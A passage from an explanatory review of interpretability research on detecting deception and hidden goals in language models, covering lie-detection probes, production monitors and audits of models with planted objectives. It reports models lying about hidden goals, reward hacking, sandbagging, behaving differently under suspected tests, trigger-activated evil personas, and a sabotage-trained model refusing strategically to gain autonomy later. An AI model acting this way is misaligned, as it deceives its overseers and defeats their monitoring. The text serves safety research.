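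The new training set adds some of the missing combinations. It includes questions that the model has been told to answer incorrectly, each with a true and a false answer, so that the false answer is the one that follows the instruction. The probe trained on it scored at least 0.90 on both role-play tests for all three models. Its perfect score on the brackets test is weaker evidence, because the researchers designed the training set to remove that particular confusion.

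They expect that others remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the brackets test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same instruction to play a character. The three tests didn't cover whatever caused this low score.

### How many directions does deception have?

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive arguments for wrong answers from honest arguments. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions of these larger models trained to reason.

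They then removed the direction a probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this many times. They found 20 directions that encode deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

These counts are evidence against a single deception direction, but they don't measure how many separate things the models represent, because the count depends on which probe we happen to find first. In the two-coordinate example, removing the falsehood probe's direction leaves the intent probe's, so we would count two. But a probe with equal weights on both coordinates also fits the training data perfectly. Removing that probe's direction first would move every example to (0, 0), and we would count one.

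It is more useful to ask whether a probe works on new kinds of lies. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that, of three probes tested on a dataset about models' knowledge of hazardous subjects, only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies. So the activations contained the information, but the probes trained on other lies did not detect it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) responds to this kind of problem by using separate probes for different types of deception.

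### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried the opposite approach, training a single probe on far more varied data. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. They trained linear probes and also more powerful ones that combine several layers and many positions in the text.

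To test the probes, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then supplied the answer "Yes" or "No" and compared each probe's scores for the two answers. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changes both scores equally, such as the subject of the conversation.

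On two sets of simulated tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. The difference was larger when the researchers set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of innocent steps. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. But the researchers chose these settings using the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be different on new data.

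These agents were following instructions to pursue the side task, and their actions were visible. A harder test is to detect a lie that no one could identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the conversations had the same structure.

This is good evidence that a probe can detect more than the wording of a lie, but reading the activations may not have been necessary. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for a much simpler method. The simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying the lie.

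### Whose belief?

One of the eight models recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who want to rent computer chips, and denies doing so on purpose. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe is correct not to flag a lie. They give a similar explanation for their worst result, an AUROC of 0.63 on a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

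The explanation is plausible, and other methods of reading the activations gave it some support in the mathematics case. But if a probe doesn't detect deception and we take that as a sign that the model doesn't believe it is lying, we can no longer count the result as an error. To test the probe, we need independent evidence of whether the model believes it is lying.

Levinstein and Herrmann have also questioned whether we can build lie detectors on what a model "believes". A direction that separates true statements from false ones might track belief, or it might track which statements are likely in a given context or which ones the current character would accept. Von Klinski and colleagues' results show that a probe's performance can depend heavily on details unrelated to belief. The first two probes in their table were trained on the same facts, but putting the facts in a chat format and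 reading the activations at the end of the turn raised the AUROC on the first role-play test from 0.63 to 0.90.

### What each claim requires

Researchers and developers draw several kinds of conclusions from internal measurements, and some need much more evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the basis matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "This score predicts the behaviour we labelled, with this error rate" | Reliable labels, and tests on cases like those the monitor will meet | No |
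| "The model represents that it is lying" | Interventions that show the model uses the representation, and success on new kinds of lies | Only for the direction or subspace in question |
| "Nothing deceptive is present, because no feature was active" | A dictionary that includes everything relevant, with correct labels | Yes, for the whole dictionary |

### Monitors in production

A monitor only has to support the first claim. If it catches enough bad behaviour with few enough false alarms, it doesn't matter whether the direction it measures is one the network itself uses or a mixture of several such directions.

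The acceptable error rate depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an agent's steps is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of these and 1% of the rest. In a million steps, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A probe that takes little compute could still be valuable as a first filter if the steps it flags get a more careful check.

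OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's internal use. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says internal monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

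Developers also use internal evidence to investigate incidents. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Not every investigation uses such evidence. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither mentions activations or interpretability. METR's investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

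### Does the model know?

In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Models know when they're reward hacking*, whose title makes the second kind of claim. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating instead of doing what the task's designers wanted. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, and identified a direction in the models' activations that accompanies it.

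Goodfire checked what the direction means by finding the passages of ordinary text that activate it most. These included one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and one about an AI system that hid information it would need later. This shows that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating. But a model might represent cheating as a topic without recognising that it is cheating, so these passages alone don't justify saying that the model "knows" it is. The probes can still be useful monitors, and Goodfire reports that they catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

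Researchers have stronger evidence about a different belief, that a situation is only a test. According to Henry's account of Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Researchers looked for directions that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

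Steering the model away from these directions made it mention tests less often. With some of the directions, it also took harmful actions in up to 8–9% of cases, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the changes weren't just a result of disturbing the model. This is evidence that the model uses what these directions represent.

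The steering experiment doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under both interpretations, harmful actions would become more common when the model is less aware of being tested. To tell the interpretations apart, we would need evidence about why the model behaved well, and the experiment only shows that its awareness affected its behaviour.

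Steering experiments also measure average effects, but an investigator usually wants to know whether a representation caused one particular lie. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate question that requires stronger evidence, since a direction can affect behaviour in general without having caused a given lie.

### Translating activations into words

A tool that describes activations in plain language seems to avoid the need to choose a basis. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation vector into a description and another to turn the description back into the vector. They reward the pair for reconstructing the vector accurately. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested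 but didn't say so.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't determine what the words mean, much as it doesn't determine an autoencoder's coordinates. If the first model swapped "honest" and "deceptive", and the second model learned the swapped meanings, it would reconstruct the vectors just as accurately. Both models start as copies of the one under study, which makes the ordinary meanings more likely, but training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with independent methods.

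### When no feature is active

The third claim is the hardest to support. SAE dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained and miss features that other training runs find, so deception could be in what they leave out.

Even a dictionary with no gaps might not have a feature for deception. It could have one feature for "this statement is false" and another for "the user should believe this", each also active in harmless situations. A lie would then show up as both features active together, so the dictionary would capture all the relevant information without having a feature labelled "deception". A different dictionary with the same span might have a single feature for the combination. The claim that nothing deceptive is active can therefore depend on which dictionary we use, in a way that a monitor's error rate doesn't.

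The measurement also covers only the inputs we try. An auditor who tested the Bird Labs model as a free user would find almost no sign of lying, and might be right about those conversations, even though the model lies to business customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly conclude that their own probes may detect nothing before a model's release if the harmful persona isn't active during the tests.

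## What can internal measurements show about a model's goals?

We can know that a model is lying without knowing why. For that we need to know its goals, and opposite goals can lead to the same action. In a transcript published by Anthropic, a user pressed a model to deploy something without proper approval. The model, which had been built to sabotage the company, wrote that refusing might build trust and give it "more autonomy later for actual sabotage". It then refused, as a loyal model would have done.

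We might tell the two apart by watching what they do when sabotage looks safe. But some ambiguity would remain even if we knew what an agent would do in every possible situation.

### One choice, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each possible action, and a planner, which uses the scores to choose an action. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, so they allowed the planner to be irrational in any way. The table gives three explanations for an agent that always picks A over B.

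| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Takes A, whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour, however complicated, can be explained as that of an agent that maximises its reward, one that minimises its reward, or one that follows rules and has no goals. Every other reward function also fits the behaviour, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores it and produces the behaviour anyway.

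The explanations imply the same behaviour for the agent as it is, but different behaviour if one part changed. If further training made the agent better at getting what it wants, the maximiser would still pick A, but the minimiser would switch to B.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the minimiser and the rule-follower, even though both look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. A planner and a reward function together determine the behaviour, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The rule-follower is hardly more complex than the behaviour, since it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. And we can turn any maximiser into a minimiser by adding two minus signs, which takes very little code in any reasonable programming language.

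They also argue that the explanation we would find most sensible is usually more complex than the contrived ones. A sensible explanation of a person's behavior would have to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. It would also have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

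Simplicity can still reveal structure in behaviour. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of 100 options, and its choices always follow one ranking. Listing the 4,950 choices separately takes 4,950 bits, while listing the ranking takes about 525, so the ranking is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But it doesn't show whether the agent is a maximiser with the ranking as its reward, a minimiser with the reversed ranking as its reward, or a rule-follower with the ranking as part of its rule.

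Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want.

### Looking inside the agent

Their theorem covers only behaviour, but we can also inspect a network's internals. Suppose we find that the network computes a number for each option, 1 for A and 0 for B, and that a later layer picks the option with the larger number. If we raise B's number to 2, the network picks B, so it isn't following a rule that always picks A.

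The experiment doesn't rule out the minimiser, because we can reverse the signs and say that the network picks the option with the smaller number. Like the AND and OR readings of a single gate, these are two descriptions of the same mechanism. To choose between them we need an assumption, and *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) provides one. A system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Under this assumption, an agent that always picks A can't want B most, unless it has false beliefs about what its choices lead to.

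So internal evidence can narrow the options, provided that we find the right kind of variable. A good candidate for a goal would meet three conditions:

- Its value indicates what the model is aiming at.
- The model uses it in many situations, including ones unlike those where researchers found it.
- Changing it redirects many kinds of behaviour towards the new target.

A thermostat's setting meets the first condition but meets the others only in a very limited way, because a thermostat can only turn the heating on and off.

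### Concepts are not goals

Chalmers explains why the first condition is hard to meet. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know which, the model might have it as a goal, believe that someone else has that goal, or be considering it for the sake of argument. We therefore need to identify both the whole proposition and the model's attitude to it.

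He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgments. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move will win with probability 0.8, and then the goal of making that move.

Current methods are a long way from identifying a model's goals. Probes need examples with known answers, which are easier to find for facts than for goals. SAEs mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions, and some of their features may not correspond to concepts at all. For example, a feature for sycophancy may be active whenever a model flatters someone, but a model can flatter people without having the goal of doing so, or even the concept of flattery. A model's written reasoning contains whole propositions, but it can be incomplete or misleading.

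### A direction for preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences rather than concepts in two language models. They offered the models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose. From these choices they calculated a preference score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

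A probe could do well at this just by detecting harmful tasks, which these models tend to avoid. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful responses 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics when Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that represents the content of text, still scored the harmful responses lower.

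Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's choices by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push towards it. A random direction had no effect. This is better evidence than the swaps that produced parasite features, because the maps used in those swaps were trained to change the output, while the probe was trained only to predict preferences.

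There is good evidence that a variable in Gemma influences its choices between tasks, but the variable doesn't fully meet the three conditions. It measures only how much the model favours something, and what the model favours has to be read from the words of the task. When Gilg and colleagues steered the evil character along this direction, its average rating for evilness rose from 3.1 to 4.9, on a scale that starts at 1, while the ordinary assistant's stayed at about 1. A monitor that measured only this direction couldn't distinguish a strong preference for helping from a strong preference for harm.

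The other two conditions hold only in some cases. The probe trained on the ordinary assistant partly predicted the preferences of characters that the researchers created with prompts. But when they retrained Qwen to be sadistic, the original probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the model's new preferences. Steering changed Qwen's chance of choosing a task by just 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, though the Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks.

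### Directions for character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters a model can play. They had three models answer questions in up to 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the averages. The first component ran from roles like "consultant" and "reviewer" to ones like "ghost" and "bard". The roles lined up along it almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The third component was much less consistent, with a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and almost none with Gemma.

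The agreement on the first component is a striking case of recurrence, but all three models played roles from the same list, which the researchers wrote with the help of another language model. Lu and colleagues also found a similar axis by subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant. At the middle layer, the two directions were up to 45° apart but worked equally well for changing behaviour, so their usefulness gives no reason to treat one rather than the other as the model's own axis.

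Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. Limiting how far activations could move in that direction reduced harmful responses without making the models less capable. These results are useful for safety, but they aren't evidence about goals, because two characters with the same role, such as consultant, can have quite different aims.

The meaning of a character direction can also change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divides evil behaviour into four kinds, including sadism and harm done to serve an ideal. The direction for "evil" kept shifting, especially early in training, and sadism at first became more common. The paper concludes that different directions correspond to different versions of the character, so the same label may mean different things at different stages of training.

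Some character directions become active only on certain inputs. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to behave in an evil way after a trigger. Activity along the model's "evil" direction rose sharply when the trigger appeared, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger could easily miss the rise.

### Does the model have goals at all?

Philosophers disagree about what any of this evidence could establish. Dennett's intentional stance (1987) predicts what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks that any system this strategy predicts well enough has beliefs and desires. The assumption of rationality rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's minimiser, which is as irrational as an agent can be. On this view, measuring activations helps only if it leads to better predictions.

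*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) contrasts this with representationalism, which also requires an internal state with the right content and the right role in the model's processing. The three conditions above are closer to representationalism. Chalmers also thinks internal mechanisms matter, but he uses "goal" in a broad sense that applies even to thermostats, which lets him avoid the question of whether models have minds.

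Sceptics argue that the evidence does not justify attributing goals to a model, partly because a model can play many characters, so any goals may belong to a passing role. Beckmann and Butlin also describe Birch's argument that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for any lasting individual to exist, which would make the character we seem to be talking to an illusion. They reply that a model's attention layers carry much more information from one step to the next than the transcript alone could. They leave open whether the best candidate for a mind is the model running in one conversation, a character within that conversation, or a character that recurs across conversations.

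The sceptics have a strong case against attributing one set of goals to a model. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the characters a model plays and found no clear sign of one. But a model can still have stable preferences while playing one character, and these may be enough to cause harm. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also produce an evil character that reappears in unrelated situations. The claim "this model wants power" may therefore be too broad, but we can test a narrower one, such as "this character reliably seeks more access during long tasks".

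### Changing the dictionary

Adding Gilg and colleagues' vector to Gemma's activations has the same effect on its choices whichever set of features, or dictionary, we use to describe those activations. The claim that this vector controls the choice therefore doesn't depend on the dictionary. But the vector might be a single feature in one dictionary and a sum of fifty in another, so the claim that Gemma has a single preference feature may depend on which one we use, as may any count of a model's goals based on its features.

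Other vectors would also work as predictors. Gilg and colleagues report that several perpendicular directions track the model's preferences, and they claim only that such a direction exists. When they retrained the probe without one of their five sources of tasks, its direction turned by 16° to 45°, depending on which source they left out. The preference scores hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.93.

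Claims about the content of a model's goal still make sense without a privileged basis if we state them as predictions. If we say that a model is trying to sell bottled water, we can predict that it will recommend bottled water in new conversations, and that some change to its activations will make it promote something else. These predictions don't depend on whether our dictionary has one feature for "sell bottled water" or separate ones for "sell" and "bottled water".

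### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods on a model to which they have given a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal it, then asked teams of people to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

A team can attempt this test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that repeated the test many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed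 this in conversation with the model.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were both key to the agents' success on this test. This is encouraging for internal measurements, but Anthropic had also used the test to develop the agents, so the results may not carry over to other models.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone.

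The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, without measuring anything inside the model being tested. For example, a prompt might supply the start of that model's answer or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. These methods succeeded in 52–58% of attempts. SAEs gave little benefit overall for any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

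SAEs did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them, although two of the prompting methods reached 15 of 16. In another case, SAE features pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was writing code that only passed particular tests. The low scores may therefore be due as much to the investigator as to the features, and a more capable investigator might make better use of them.

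*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with models trained to keep a secret. SAEs consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but starting the model's answer with words like "My secret is" worked better. But prompting doesn't always work. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

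### Why a planted objective is easier to find

Training a model to have one unusual behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The type of training also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the hidden behaviour and others on examples of it. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from descriptions, and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from examples and been trained more strongly against confessing. A goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no such descriptions to find.

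All 56 models also had a hidden goal, and the investigator always had to make ten guesses. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often it would report a hidden goal in a model that has none. To measure that, researchers would need to include ordinary models without telling the investigator which ones they are.

Even a correct description of a hidden behaviour may not identify a goal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one of their hidden behaviours as always flattering the user, and another as secretly wanting the user to become attached. They planted both with the same training methods, and the investigator succeeds if it describes the behaviour correctly, so the test can't distinguish a goal from a habit. A better test would block the usual behaviour, for example by having the user ask for short, impersonal answers. A model that only has a habit of writing warmly should then stop,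 but we would expect one that aims at attachment to try something else, such as giving the user reasons to come back tomorrow.
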